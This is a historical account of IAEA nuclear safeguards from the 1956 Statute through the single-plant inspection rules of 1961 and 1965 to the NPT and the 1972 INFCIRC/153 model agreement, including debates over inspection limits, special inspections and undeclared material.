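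Article III lists the agency's functions, most of which promote atomic energy by helping research, arranging supplies, exchanging information, and training scientists. Its fifth paragraph covers safeguards, which can begin with an agency project, a request from the parties to a supply arrangement, or a state's own request, an option added by Thailand's amendment. In all three cases, inspection begins only with a government's consent.

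Once it has started, Article XII gives the agency wide rights.

| Subject | What the agency may do under Article XII |
|---|---|
| Plant design | Examine the design, and approve it only if the plant will serve no military purpose, meets safety standards and allows effective safeguards |
| Records | Require operating records and call for progress reports |
| Reprocessing | Approve the method for separating plutonium, and require the state to deposit any surplus with the agency |
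| Inspectors | Send them in with "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone who works with the safeguarded items |
| Violations | Suspend or end assistance, and withdraw the material and equipment |

The Agency's right to hold surplus plutonium is a remnant of the international custody that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had wanted. The Statute also gives inspectors broader access than governments would tolerate in practice. Article XII itself lets a state send its own officials with the inspectors, and in 1961 the Board required at least a week's notice for all but special inspections.

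Article XII does not cover every nuclear plant in a state. If a state obtains one research reactor through the agency and builds a second with its own uranium, inspectors can enter the first at any time, question the operators and track the plutonium from its spent fuel, but they have no right to enter the second. They could not enter the first either if the state had bought it directly from a foreign government and neither side had asked for IAEA safeguards. How widely Article XII applied therefore depended on how much nuclear trade went through the agency.

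### The bank stays empty

The founders expected the Agency's bank of nuclear material to do a lot of trade. Article IX covers depots, protection against "forcible seizure" and spreading stocks so that no country or region would hold too much. The article on staff defines the term to include guards. But members could contribute as much or as little material as they liked, and could keep it in their own stores until somebody needed it.

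On the day the Statute opened for signature, Strauss read out a message from the president. *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute* (Eisenhower, 1956) offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match whatever other members gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union pledged up to 50 kilograms and Britain 20, so the United States had offered nearly 99 per cent of the initial total. The American uranium came from 20,000 kilograms that Washington had already set aside for the civil programmes of friendly nations, so it took nothing further from the military stock, and the pledges did not amount to a joint reduction of the two rivals' arsenals.

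Almost none of the material reached Vienna, and the agency built no store and hired no guards. Fischer gives several reasons in his history. Nuclear power grew more slowly than expected, and buyers found it simpler and no more expensive to deal directly with a supplier. Many members of Congress preferred direct supply because it let them choose who received American material and keep it away from the Soviet Union and its allies. The agency also had no safeguards system to offer.

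That last reason explains less than the others, because the United States had chosen the direct route before the agency existed. Eisenhower counted agreements with 37 nations by October 1956 and negotiations with 14 more. The Soviet Union had concluded similar agreements with 26 countries by 1968. It did not ask for inspection, but recipients had to promise peaceful use and return the used fuel, which left them no plutonium to divert if they complied. Most of the American agreements provided for the IAEA to take over inspection eventually, but they did nothing for the agency in the meantime. Sterling Cole, the former congressman whom Washington had installed as the first Director General, complained loudly about them.

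Fischer, who worked for the preparatory commission in 1957, counted four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for the agency and judged that none was then "in early prospect". The disarmament mechanism would not work. There was a glut of fissile material and cheap nuclear power was still far off, so there was little demand for the agency to meet. It had no safeguards and nothing to apply them to. It was also meant to be the world's clearing house for nuclear information, but the UN's 1955 Geneva conference had already released most of the secrets, and the UN also ran the next one in 1958. Fischer's verdict, written thirty years later, is a little harsh on an organisation a few months old, but nothing in the record for the next three years contradicts it.

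### What the money and staff went on

The early IAEA was roughly a promotion agency in what its staff did, but its first budget cannot prove this. The IAEA's *Appropriation for the Financial Year Ending 31 December 1958* (1957) provided $4,089,000, including $624,000 for the preparatory work and the first conference. The remaining $3,465,000 for 1958 is divided by type of expense, such as $1,100,000 for salaries and $125,000 for travel. Only the $100,000 for seminars and scientific meetings is clearly for promotion, and no line mentions safeguards.

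The *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) sets out the plans behind the budget. Its introduction calls a reliable safeguards system an "equally important part" of the agency's foundation, but the detailed programme begins with research, radioisotopes, reactors, supplies and the exchange of information. The commission recommended an early emphasis on training and technical assistance, and set a target of $250,000 in voluntary gifts for fellowships. Fischer describes its treatment of safeguards as perfunctory and attributes this to the gap between Western, Soviet and Indian views.

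Early staffing also favoured promotion over safeguards. Member states offered 140 fellowships in 1958, while the safeguards division had no staff until July of that year, when Cole appointed a Canadian physicist to run it. The Board had spent 25 meetings arguing over whether to recruit anyone. That dispute is a reason to be careful with the label, though, since governments fought over inspection precisely because the agency had the power to do it. The promotion was also modest. With no fuel to distribute and few reactors to arrange, the agency mostly sent experts, trained scientists and encouraged the use of radioisotopes. In *Looking back*, Fischer points out that the Statute mentions neither technical assistance nor radioisotopes.

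### Promotion against control

American officials saw the conflict between the two halves of the mandate before the conference met. According to the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Fischer quotes, promotion and control "were contradictory", and success in one tended to hurt the other. A task force estimated that one moderate-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, asked whether the United States should drop the policy but decided against it, because the technology would spread anyway and other suppliers would worry less about diversion.

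Roehrlich's book, which Reyes calls the first comprehensive and independent study of the agency, centres on the contradiction. She asks why an organisation with conflicting missions and two patrons hostile to each other did not fail, and argues that it thrived through the Cold War. But Reyes thinks the agency survived because it could never hold the great powers to account, and he doubts that many people would call it thriving.

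Reyes's argument is the stronger one for the years before 1961. But promoting nuclear technology attracted members, which control could not have done. Developing countries wanted reactors, isotopes and training, and most had no interest in foreign inspectors. An agency that offered only inspection in 1956 would probably have consisted of the United States and a few allies. Attracting members this way meant that the agency had to help spread the technology it was supposed to monitor.

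It is harder to establish how much this help contributed to the spread of weapons. Roehrlich reports that states which received atomic technical assistance have been more likely to pursue weapons programmes. The finding deserves weight, but a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil help first, so that ambition may explain part of the link. The finding also concerns states that pursued weapons, whether or not they obtained them. The IAEA's own assistance was tiny compared with what governments supplied directly and what scientists published. At Geneva in 1955, France released the technology for reprocessing spent fuel, until then a closely guarded secret, which probably helped would-be bomb makers more than several years of IAEA fellowships did.

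Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether Atoms for Peace helped countries get the bomb. Israel received a small research reactor under the American programme, but it built its bomb with the Dimona reactor and the reprocessing technology that France agreed to provide after the Suez crisis, outside any IAEA arrangement. Suez, not civil aid, also persuaded the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, to press ahead with a French bomb he had previously opposed. *History of the IAEA* estimates that by the 1990s 40 to 50 nations could have made a simple nuclear device and that most held back for political reasons. Atoms for Peace probably helped some of them gain that ability sooner.

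India is the clearest case of a state using civil nuclear aid to make a weapon. Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor on India's promise of peaceful use, without inspections, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974. Two IAEA inspectors were visiting the country at the time. According to Reyes, one of them noticed people smirking at his hotel that morning and then learned of the test from the newspapers.

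## Inspecting single plants: the first rules, 1958 to 1968

Article XII gave the IAEA's inspectors broad rights, but it did not specify how often they could visit a reactor, what the operator had to report, or how much uranium was too little to need safeguards. The Board of Governors had to settle these details, but several of its members were reluctant to do so. In June 1958 India proposed that the agency do without a safeguards division for the time being. Egypt, Indonesia, and the Soviet Union and its allies backed the proposal, but the Board rejected it by 17 votes to 6, according to *History of the IAEA*.

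### Three tonnes of uranium for Japan

A small uranium transaction involving Canada and Japan started the IAEA's work on inspection rules. Japan planned a 10-megawatt research reactor, JRR-3, that would run on natural uranium, and asked the IAEA to supply the fuel. Canada gave the agency about three tonnes free, and the agency sold it to Japan for $35.50 a kilogram. Because the uranium passed through the agency, the Board had to decide what Article XII meant in practice. In January 1959, after several days of argument, it approved one-off terms by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

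The IAEA's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* (1959) gives those terms. Japan had to send design information before delivery, number every fuel element, and report twice a year on where the uranium was. It also had to report any incident in which it lost more than 150 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the supply. The agency would send staff to check the stocks just before the reactor first sustained a chain reaction. The staff could take samples, test instruments and use the full access that Article XII allowed.

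That visit probably never took place. The general rules the Board adopted in 1961 exempted countries with no more than 10 tonnes of natural uranium in declared peaceful use. Japan was under the limit, so in February 1962 the Board cancelled the checks against diversion, as the Director General explained in a letter in the IAEA's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* (1962). The agency made its first inspection that year, at a research reactor in Norway.

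The exemption also covered plutonium made from the uranium. A reactor like JRR-3 makes very roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, or up to about 3 kilograms a year. That was a lot to leave unchecked, though nobody seriously suspected Japan. The deal mattered mainly as a precedent, because the Board had accepted that supplying even unenriched uranium could lead to inspection.

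### The rules of 1961

Negotiating new terms for every shipment would have been slow and contentious, so in May 1959 the Secretariat gave the Board a draft of general rules. According to a U.S. State Department report, the Indian Governor "ably led" the opposition in the first formal debate that June, and the Soviet Union took little active part. The Board sent the draft through two committees and then to the General Conference, which voted 43 to 19 to take note of it. The Board approved the rules on 31 January 1961.

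The first rules are usually called INFCIRC/26, after their number in the agency's series of information circulars. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) limited them to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, the material those reactors used and produced, and small research laboratories. The rules did not cover mines or ore-processing plants, and they exempted reactors below 3 megawatts, up to a total of 6 megawatts per country. *History of the IAEA* quotes a description of the text as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history".

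The number of inspections depended on how much bomb material a reactor used or could make in a year. A reactor that handled between 1 and 5 kilograms of plutonium, or its equivalent in uranium, could receive one routine inspection a year. Each further 5 kilograms allowed one more, up to six. The drafters wanted the measurement error that built up between visits to stay below 0.2 kilograms. With one visit for every 5 kilograms, this required measurements accurate to within about 4 per cent.

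In June 1961 the Board added the Inspectors' Document, which gave the host government a good deal of control over each visit. The government could reject an inspector, or withdraw its approval later, and could decide where inspectors entered the country and which routes they took. If it kept refusing the people the Director General proposed, he could only refer the matter to the Board.

Some of the narrowness was deliberate. The IAEA text promised procedures for other kinds of plant "as the probable need for them becomes evident" and a general review after two years. A declassified paper in the National Security Archive, apparently written for the June 1959 debate, recommended starting with only the kinds of plant that would soon need inspection. It added that governments would eventually have to work out stricter measures for larger plants. This is reasonable evidence of a plan to extend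 the rules in stages to more types of plant, but nothing in that plan committed a government to open all its plants.

### The case against inspecting only buyers

India's main complaint was that inspection discriminated against countries that needed outside help, while the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which were making bombs, did not have to open any plants to inspectors. Some governments also feared that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets or delay construction. Romania's delegate argued that safeguards could have no real effect while the main producers of fissile material remained outside the system. At the 1960 General Conference, India and four other Asian countries proposed a voluntary system that states would run themselves.

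The United States had already strengthened their case in 1958, when it agreed to supply reactors and fuel to Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European countries, and let Euratom do its own inspecting. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's Director General, protested to President Eisenhower. The American Governor on the Board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But the State Department cared more about binding West Germany into a united Western Europe, and Euratom already had a working inspection system while the IAEA had none. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978, so they mostly inspected developing countries and Japan.

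Supporters of safeguards replied that no country had to accept them. The American physicist Isidor Rabi had made this argument at technical talks in Geneva in 1955. *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich, 2018) describes the talks using the agency's archives. Rabi argued that a country asking for a kilogram of enriched uranium was entering a contract, and that supervision was one of its terms. This answers the charge of coercion fairly well, but it is weaker on discrimination, since a country that could make its own fuel never had to sign the contract.

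The United States also offered the IAEA four of its own reactors to inspect, and the agency arranged to do so in 1962. This gave inspectors practice on different designs but did little to make the burden equal, because the inspections could not reveal anything about US weapons material, which was made elsewhere.

The critics won concessions in the rules. The 1961 rules partly met Homi Bhabha's 1956 objection that inspection would never end, by covering plutonium made from supplied uranium but not new plutonium made by using that plutonium as fuel. The 1965 rules closed this gap but required the agency to "avoid hampering a State's economic or technological development".

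### The Soviet Union changes sides

In 1961 the General Conference confirmed the Swedish physicist Sigvard Eklund as Cole's successor. Vassily Emelyanov, the Soviet Governor, walked out and announced that he would not speak to Eklund or answer his letters. Soviet officials were then describing safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists had designed to throttle developing countries' nuclear progress. But in June 1963 Emelyanov voted to extend the rules to large reactors, and told a startled Board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

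*History of the IAEA* says there is "no doubt" that the underlying cause was Soviet concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. The Euratom agreement had left Moscow with no oversight of the country it distrusted most, and therefore little reason to help the IAEA. Consistent with this explanation, Poland and Czechoslovakia offered in 1966 to put all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards if West Germany did the same.

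Germany explains the timing less well, because Moscow was already worried about Germany in 1958 and in 1963 still had no assurance that IAEA inspectors would ever work there. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow both wanted a calmer relationship, and Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French Governor on the Board, thought this was the chief cause. The Soviet Union had also fallen out with China after helping its bomb programme. Khrushchev, not always a reliable witness, later claimed that Soviet staff had packed a prototype bomb for China before he stopped the shipment. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, came too late to explain the vote, but it probably strengthened the new policy. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet arms control diplomat whom Roehrlich quotes, said that Russia became "more Catholic than the Pope" about safeguards around 1963 and 1964.

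India had already stopped resisting the extension to large reactors. In February 1963 the Board agreed to it in principle without a dissenting vote. *History of the IAEA* suggests that India kept quiet because the change would let inspectors cover the power reactors India was buying from Canada and the United States. The Board gave final approval on 26 February 1964, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964).

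### How a single-plant agreement worked

The Board then had the whole text rewritten. The rewrite took a year, and the new version, INFCIRC/66, passed in February 1965 by 22 votes to none, with two abstentions. The Board added rules for reprocessing plants in 1966 and for plants that convert nuclear material or make fuel in 1968. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the complete text.

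| Subject | Rules of 1961 | Rules of 1965, as extended to 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Reactors below 100 megawatts of heat | Reactors of any size; reprocessing, conversion and fuel fabrication plants |
| Plutonium made with inspected plutonium | Outside | Inside, apart from exemptions |
| Plant design | The agency approves it, and considers whether it would further a military purpose | The agency reviews it only to see whether inspection would work |
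| Routine visits to a reactor | At most six a year | At most 12 a year, or access at all times for the largest |

The rules had no force until a government signed an agreement that included them. An agreement that covered a reactor also covered any nuclear material that went through it. An agreement that covered only a batch of fuel let inspectors follow the fuel and the plutonium produced from it.

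For a reactor, the state sent the agency two to 12 routine reports a year on its nuclear material and how the plant had run. The state had to report at once if material went missing beyond normal losses. Inspectors could not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. They could make a special inspection if a report gave them reason to, or if something unforeseen needed immediate action.

How often inspectors could visit depended on the amount of nuclear material, measured in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 10 kilograms at 90 per cent counts as 10 × 0.9², or 8.1, and 10 kilograms at 20 per cent counts as 0.4. Unless another figure for the reactor was larger, the 90 per cent fuel allowed two routine visits a year and the 20 per cent fuel allowed none.

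The calculation used the largest of three quantities: the material in the reactor, the amount passing through it each year, and the most it could produce in a year. Fifty tonnes of natural uranium counted as 5 effective kilograms. But if the reactor using that uranium could make 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, the reactor counted as 40 effective kilograms and could receive eight visits. Above 60 effective kilograms, inspectors had access at all times. For reprocessing plants, that threshold was 5 effective kilograms a year, because they yield separated plutonium.

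In 1967 the agency tested its methods at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York. Ten inspectors followed ten tons of spent fuel through the plant, and less than 0.3 per cent of the material was unaccounted for at the end. The agency did not write a similar annex for enrichment plants, although the 1965 text listed them among the principal kinds of nuclear plant.

### Taking over American inspections

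American inspectors were already checking the plants and fuel the United States had sold abroad. In 1958 Japan had suggested that the IAEA take over these inspections, and Washington agreed to do so once the agency was ready. On 23 September 1963, three months after Emelyanov's vote, the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed an agreement covering two large reactors and 11 smaller installations. Britain and Japan said they would make the same arrangement for British-supplied plants, including a power station at Tokai.

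The United States now insisted on IAEA safeguards in every new or amended supply agreement, except with Euratom. All its partners but Japan objected strongly at first, because they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and the IAEA might send nationals of a hostile country. The Kennedy administration had debated for two years whether to persuade its customers or force them, and generally preferred persuasion. But many of the agreements were due for amendment and the buyers still depended on American fuel, so they gave in. The change took years, and American officials still carried out 52 inspections in five countries in 1969.

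The handover gave the IAEA the work that its empty fuel bank had not. By June 1964 its agreements covered 36 reactors in 11 states. Six years later they covered 78 reactors in 32 states, along with two pilot reprocessing plants and two other fuel plants. The annual safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to $1,272,000 in 1970.

### The uninspected plant next door

A country could lawfully run an uninspected reactor beside an inspected one, and could even reprocess fuel from both in the same plant. Inspectors could follow spent fuel from the inspected reactor through the plant and account for the plutonium, but if the country had built the plant itself, their rights there ended when the last of that material left. The same staff could then process fuel from the uninspected reactor and give the plutonium to a weapons team without breaking the country's agreement. Special inspections did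 not help, because they were limited to what the agreement already covered.

The rules for mixed fuel worked in a similar way. If inspected uranium supplied 20 per cent of the fissile atoms in an otherwise uninspected reactor, only 20 per cent of the plutonium came under safeguards. At 30 per cent or more, all of it did, so an operator could keep some plutonium outside safeguards by staying below that threshold.

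Governments knew about the gap. During the debates over the 1961 rules, Poland's Governor said that once nuclear plants became common, controls would have to apply to all of them. Few governments were ready to accept controls on all their own plants, and a supplier had no obvious right to demand inspection of plants it had not sold.

India accepted inspection of the American power reactors at Tarapur but ran CIRUS, the reactor that produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, without inspection. In 1962 and 1963 South Africa and Israel notified the IAEA of the delivery of ten tonnes of South African uranium oxide to Israel. The uranium was promised for peaceful use but was not subject to inspection. Israel was then building its uninspected reactor at Dimona. According to Roehrlich, the agency's inspections in Israel and Pakistan are still based on the 1965 rules.

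## Extending inspection to whole countries: the NPT and the 1972 model agreement

Closing the gap left by single-plant safeguards meant that governments would have to let inspectors check everything nuclear in their countries, including plants they had designed and paid for themselves. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, above all West Germany and Japan, were the hardest to persuade. They were building large nuclear industries and feared that foreign inspectors would disrupt their plants and take their secrets. Without them, the treaty would not have covered some of the countries best able to make a bomb.

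### From the Irish resolution to a treaty

In October 1958, when only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, Ireland first asked the UN General Assembly to act against their spread. It submitted a new resolution every year. France tested a bomb in 1960, and on 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted the Irish text. The resolution called for a treaty under which the nuclear powers would keep control of their weapons and the knowledge of how to make them, while other states would promise not to acquire any. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from an American national laboratory, points out that the resolution did not mention disarmament or peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

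The work passed to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, where France refused to take its seat. The committee spent its first years mainly on nuclear testing. China's first test, in October 1964, brought the number of nuclear powers to five. In August and September 1965, the United States and the Soviet Union each presented a draft treaty.

Much of their argument was about Germany. Washington had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear weapons and crews from several member countries, because its allies complained that the United States alone decided the alliance's nuclear policy. Moscow feared that this would give West Germany some control over the weapons. NATO never adopted the fleet, and the final treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The Soviet Union had also wanted to stop the nuclear powers from stationing weapons in other countries, but dropped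 that demand.

The first Soviet draft included no safeguards, although the Soviet Governor had told the IAEA's Board two years earlier that safeguards were the agency's most important task. At least at that stage, Moscow apparently cared more about keeping the bomb out of German hands than about who inspected German reactors.

The two superpowers largely wrote the final text between themselves, according to the Acronym Institute, but the other countries in Geneva changed what the treaty offered. In November 1965 several non-aligned states, led by Egypt, secured a General Assembly resolution calling for a treaty without loopholes, a step towards disarmament, and "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between countries with and without the bomb. The General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty on 12 June 1968.

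### What each side gave

The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify, and the treaty has no procedure for admitting a sixth. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear explosives and agree to inspection. In return, the treaty recognises their right to develop civil nuclear energy and promises them co-operation. Neither superpower's first draft included these provisions, but many developing countries were unlikely to support the treaty without them. Article VI also requires all members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

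The exchange was uneven. A country that broke its promise not to build a bomb risked discovery by inspectors and a report to the Security Council. But Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, and nobody checks whether the five nuclear powers are negotiating in good faith. The treaty also doesn't bar the nuclear powers from attacking members that have given up the bomb. The United States did not want to protect the Soviet Union's allies in this way, and the Soviet Union did not want to protect NATO countries that hosted American weapons.

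The non-nuclear states gained one lasting source of leverage, the treaty's limited term. The superpowers and Britain wanted a permanent treaty, but others objected to binding themselves forever in a field that was changing so fast. They compromised on a term of 25 years, after which the members would meet to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

### Who would inspect Western Europe

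In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT in which Article III, on inspection, was blank. By then the two governments agreed that there should be inspection, but not on who should do it in Western Europe. Rosenthal and colleagues call safeguards "by far" the most difficult issue in the negotiations.

Euratom's six members (West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) regarded its inspectors as part of the effort to unite Western Europe. They feared that Euratom would not survive if it lost inspections to the IAEA. The United States was sympathetic, as it had been in 1958. The Soviet Union called Euratom's system self-inspection, and distrusted it all the more because West Germany was a member. Other countries in Geneva insisted that one organisation should be responsible for inspecting every country.

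Two lawyers, George Bunn for the United States and Alexey Roschin for the Soviet Union, led the group of experts that worked out a compromise. Their wording requires each non-nuclear member to make a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, either alone or with other states. This made the IAEA the only inspectorate named in the treaty, but let Euratom keep a subordinate role as the body through which its members dealt with the agency.

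The formula left the practical division of work to be settled later. The European Commission (1979) still referred to "lengthy and difficult discussions" with the IAEA over how to carry out their agreement. Japan, which belonged to no group like Euratom, insisted on matching terms.

The rest of Article III required non-nuclear members to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, wherever it came from. It also required all members, including the nuclear powers, to insist on IAEA safeguards for the nuclear material and specialised equipment they sold to any non-nuclear state, even one outside the treaty. Some governments thought a buyer outside the treaty had to open its whole programme to inspection. The United States disagreed and continued to ask only for inspection of what it sold, partly because several of its main customers had not yet decided whether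 to ratify. A country could therefore stay out of the NPT and still buy reactors under single-plant safeguards. The main exporting countries did not jointly end this practice until 1992.

### Why five states are exempt

The nuclear powers argued that inspecting them would waste money, because a government that openly makes bombs in dedicated military plants has little reason to divert material from civil ones. This is hard to fault on diversion, but it does not answer the objection of many non-nuclear states, including some in NATO, about cost and fairness. A German company would have to stop work for inspectors, let them study its plant and keep accounts for them, while its American competitor would not.

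The United States, followed by Britain, tried to meet this objection by promising to open nearly all its civil plants to the IAEA once the treaty was in force. All five nuclear powers eventually made voluntary agreements of this kind. But Carlson and colleagues explain that under these agreements the government chooses which plants to offer and can withdraw plants or material whenever it likes. The IAEA inspects only as many of the offered plants as it can afford, and has usually cut these inspections first when money was short. The agreements gave inspectors experience with advanced plants and placed some of the burden of inspection on the nuclear powers, but they did not make that burden equal.

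### The committee in Vienna

The NPT entered into force on 5 March 1970. Countries that had already ratified it had to open talks with the IAEA within 180 days and finish them within 18 months, so the agency needed standard terms quickly. In April the Board set up a Safeguards Committee, open to every member state, to write them. The committee first met on 12 June 1970 and finished on 10 March 1971, after 82 sessions. Nearly 50 countries took part. Kurt Waldheim of Austria, later the UN Secretary-General, chaired it at first but soon left for New York. Bruno Straub, a Hungarian scientist, took over. According to *History of the IAEA*, some NATO governments had doubts about giving the post to someone from a communist country, but he did an outstanding job.

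One option was to extend the existing rules. Mexico had asked the IAEA to inspect its whole nuclear programme as part of a Latin American treaty against nuclear weapons, and the resulting agreement, in force from September 1968, used the single-plant rules of 1965. Several countries with little nuclear industry would have been content with the 1965 rules, and the Secretariat based its own draft on them. But Mexico's programme was small, and countries with many plants wanted new rules for a system that would follow material through an entire industry. An Australian government paper, the *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970), described the new task as "quite different from the original concept", but recognised that some countries disagreed.

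The industrial countries had a strong bargaining position because most of them had not yet ratified the treaty. By 5 March 1971, 63 non-nuclear states had ratified and another 33 had signed but not ratified (IAEA 1971). Werner Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, explained that a number of states with large nuclear programmes had made ratification depend on satisfactory inspection rules. In *Safeguards*, a collection of articles by five of the negotiators, he wrote that failure in the committee would have hindered ratification in a number of countries, or even made it impossible (Ungerer 1971). Strict rules could therefore have kept the countries that most needed inspecting out of the treaty. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

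The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe generally pressed for strict rules and wide access. This was easy for the first two because the rules would not apply to them. West Germany and its Euratom partners wanted to limit where inspectors could go. Much of their technical case came from the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe, which had studied a country's nuclear industry as a single flow of material. If inspectors measured that flow accurately at a few well-chosen places and used instruments in between, they would not need to move freely around the plants.

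Ryukichi Imai, of the Japan Atomic Power Company, wanted inspectors to rely largely on each country's own accounts. He wrote in the same collection as Ungerer that safeguards should not be "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". The committee accepted part of his view. The IAEA would check each state's accounts with its own measurements instead of redoing them.

The last question was who would pay, and the committee settled it by capping the contributions of the poorest members. The Board approved the model on 20 April 1971. The IAEA published it that year as INFCIRC/153, and the text in use today is a corrected reprint, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

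### Wide coverage, narrow routine

The model agreement gives the agency wide rights over nuclear material in general but narrow rights in its everyday work. The numbers in the table refer to paragraphs of INFCIRC/153.

| Subject | Clauses that widen inspection | Clauses that narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities that the state controls anywhere (1, 2) | No safeguards on uranium in mines and ore-processing plants (33) |
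| Information | The state reports all its material, and the IAEA takes its own measurements (7, 62) | The IAEA may require only the minimum it needs, and can study sensitive designs only on the state's premises (8) |
| Routine visits | Some can be unannounced (84) | Inspectors go only to agreed "strategic points", within yearly limits (76, 80) |
| Inspectors | The state must help them to do their job (9) | The state can refuse any individual inspector (9) |
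| Doubtful cases | Special inspections, and a report to the Security Council if the Board cannot rule out diversion (19, 73) | Access beyond the usual places normally needs the state's agreement (77) |

Some of the narrow clauses predated the committee. The 1965 rules already required inspectors to protect industrial secrets, avoid hampering a country's development and keep visits to the minimum. The strategic points and the yearly limits were new. The Euratom countries also got the committee to apply safeguards only to nuclear material, whereas single-plant agreements could cover plants and equipment as well.

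A strategic point is a place in a plant where inspectors can measure, contain or watch nuclear material. In a factory that makes reactor fuel, for example, they might check the scales where uranium arrives and finished fuel leaves, without seeing the machines in between that a competitor might want to copy. The negotiators differed slightly on who would choose these points. Myron Kratzer, an American negotiator, wrote that the IAEA would select them, while Ungerer wrote that the IAEA and the state would define them jointly. Both are partly right, because the agency picks the points based on the plant's design, but they then go into a detailed arrangement that the state has to accept.

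A state could have used that requirement to delay inspection for years. To prevent this, the model agreement lets inspectors start "ad hoc" inspections as soon as the state has sent in its first report. Until the two sides agree on the strategic points, inspectors can go to any location where that report, or an inspection to check it, indicates nuclear material. Operators who want to keep inspectors out of most of the plant therefore have a reason to settle the details quickly.

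The yearly inspection limits are based on the man-year, which is 300 days of work by one inspector. Each reactor adds one-sixth of a man-year, or 50 days. The IAEA can pool these days, so in a country with 12 reactors it has up to 600 days to divide among them. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, the limit is 30 × √E days a year, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. This limit is never less than 450 days. A reprocessing plant that handles 900 effective kilograms of plutonium a year can receive up to 30 × 30, or 900, inspection days, and a plant with four times that throughput can receive only twice as many.

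For reprocessing plants this was a smaller cut than it appears. The 1965 rules had allowed access at all times to plants above 5 effective kilograms a year, and 450 days are enough to keep one inspector there every day. The cut was much greater for large reactors. Inspectors could visit the largest at any time under the 1965 rules, but now had an average of 50 days for each.

The committee also limited the exemption that lets a state withdraw submarine fuel from safeguards. Otherwise, a government could have claimed that its enrichment or reprocessing plant was part of a submarine programme and kept inspectors out. Because such plants only change the composition of the material, the committee treated them as not military in themselves and therefore open to inspection. By 2020 no state had used the exemption.

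From 1974, the IAEA offered countries with almost no nuclear material a protocol that suspended most of the detailed rules, to save money and to encourage them to sign. In 2005, the agency and its members concluded that the protocol had left inspectors with too few rights, and they revised it.

### How a special inspection works

Special inspections were the main exception to the limits on access. The 1965 rules had confined them to the plants and material named in an agreement. The new agreements covered all of a state's nuclear material, so inspectors could now use a special inspection to visit places the state had never declared.

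Suppose the IAEA has reason to think a country is storing uranium in a warehouse that does not appear in the country's reports. Under paragraph 73 of the model agreement, the agency can seek a special inspection if it considers the information from the state, including explanations and the results of routine visits, inadequate for it to do its job. Paragraph 77 then requires the two sides to consult at once, and if the state agrees, inspectors go to the warehouse.

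A state that refuses access can ask the Board to consider the matter, and either side can take the dispute to three arbitrators. That could take months, which would give the state time to empty the warehouse. Under paragraph 18, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to allow it immediately, even during arbitration. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the IAEA is unable to verify that there has been no diversion, and report this to the Security Council. The state cannot take that finding to the arbitrators.

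The Board does not have to prove that the warehouse contains anything. But inspectors cannot force their way in, and the procedure depends on the Board's willingness to confront a government over a suspicion. The Euratom countries, which had fought hard to restrict routine visits, accepted special inspections with no fixed limit on access. They may have thought that requiring either the state's agreement or a Board decision gave them enough protection.

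### Did "all" include hidden material?

If a state leaves an enrichment plant out of its first report, ad hoc inspectors have no reason to go there and routine inspectors have no strategic points to visit in it, so only a special inspection could reach it. Soon after 1971, governments began to disagree about whether the IAEA's duties covered such plants.

Rosenthal and colleagues report that West Germany and Japan thought the agreements covered only what states declared. The two countries thought that an agency that searched for hidden plants would cast doubt on the honesty of countries that had given up nuclear weapons, widen the gap between them and the nuclear powers, and need more inspectors. The United States and others replied that the agency could not apply safeguards to "all" material unless it allowed for the possibility that some was hidden. Kratzer co-wrote the textbook, so this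 account comes partly from one side of the argument.

The wording favours the American reading, though not decisively. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure safeguards on all material in peaceful activities. If "all" meant only what a state had declared, a state could escape inspection by leaving material out of its declaration. West Germany and Japan could point to the words "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement" in the same paragraph, since those terms restrict the agency to minimum information and agreed strategic points. But the terms also provide for special inspections, which would have little purpose if inspectors could never go beyond what the state had reported.

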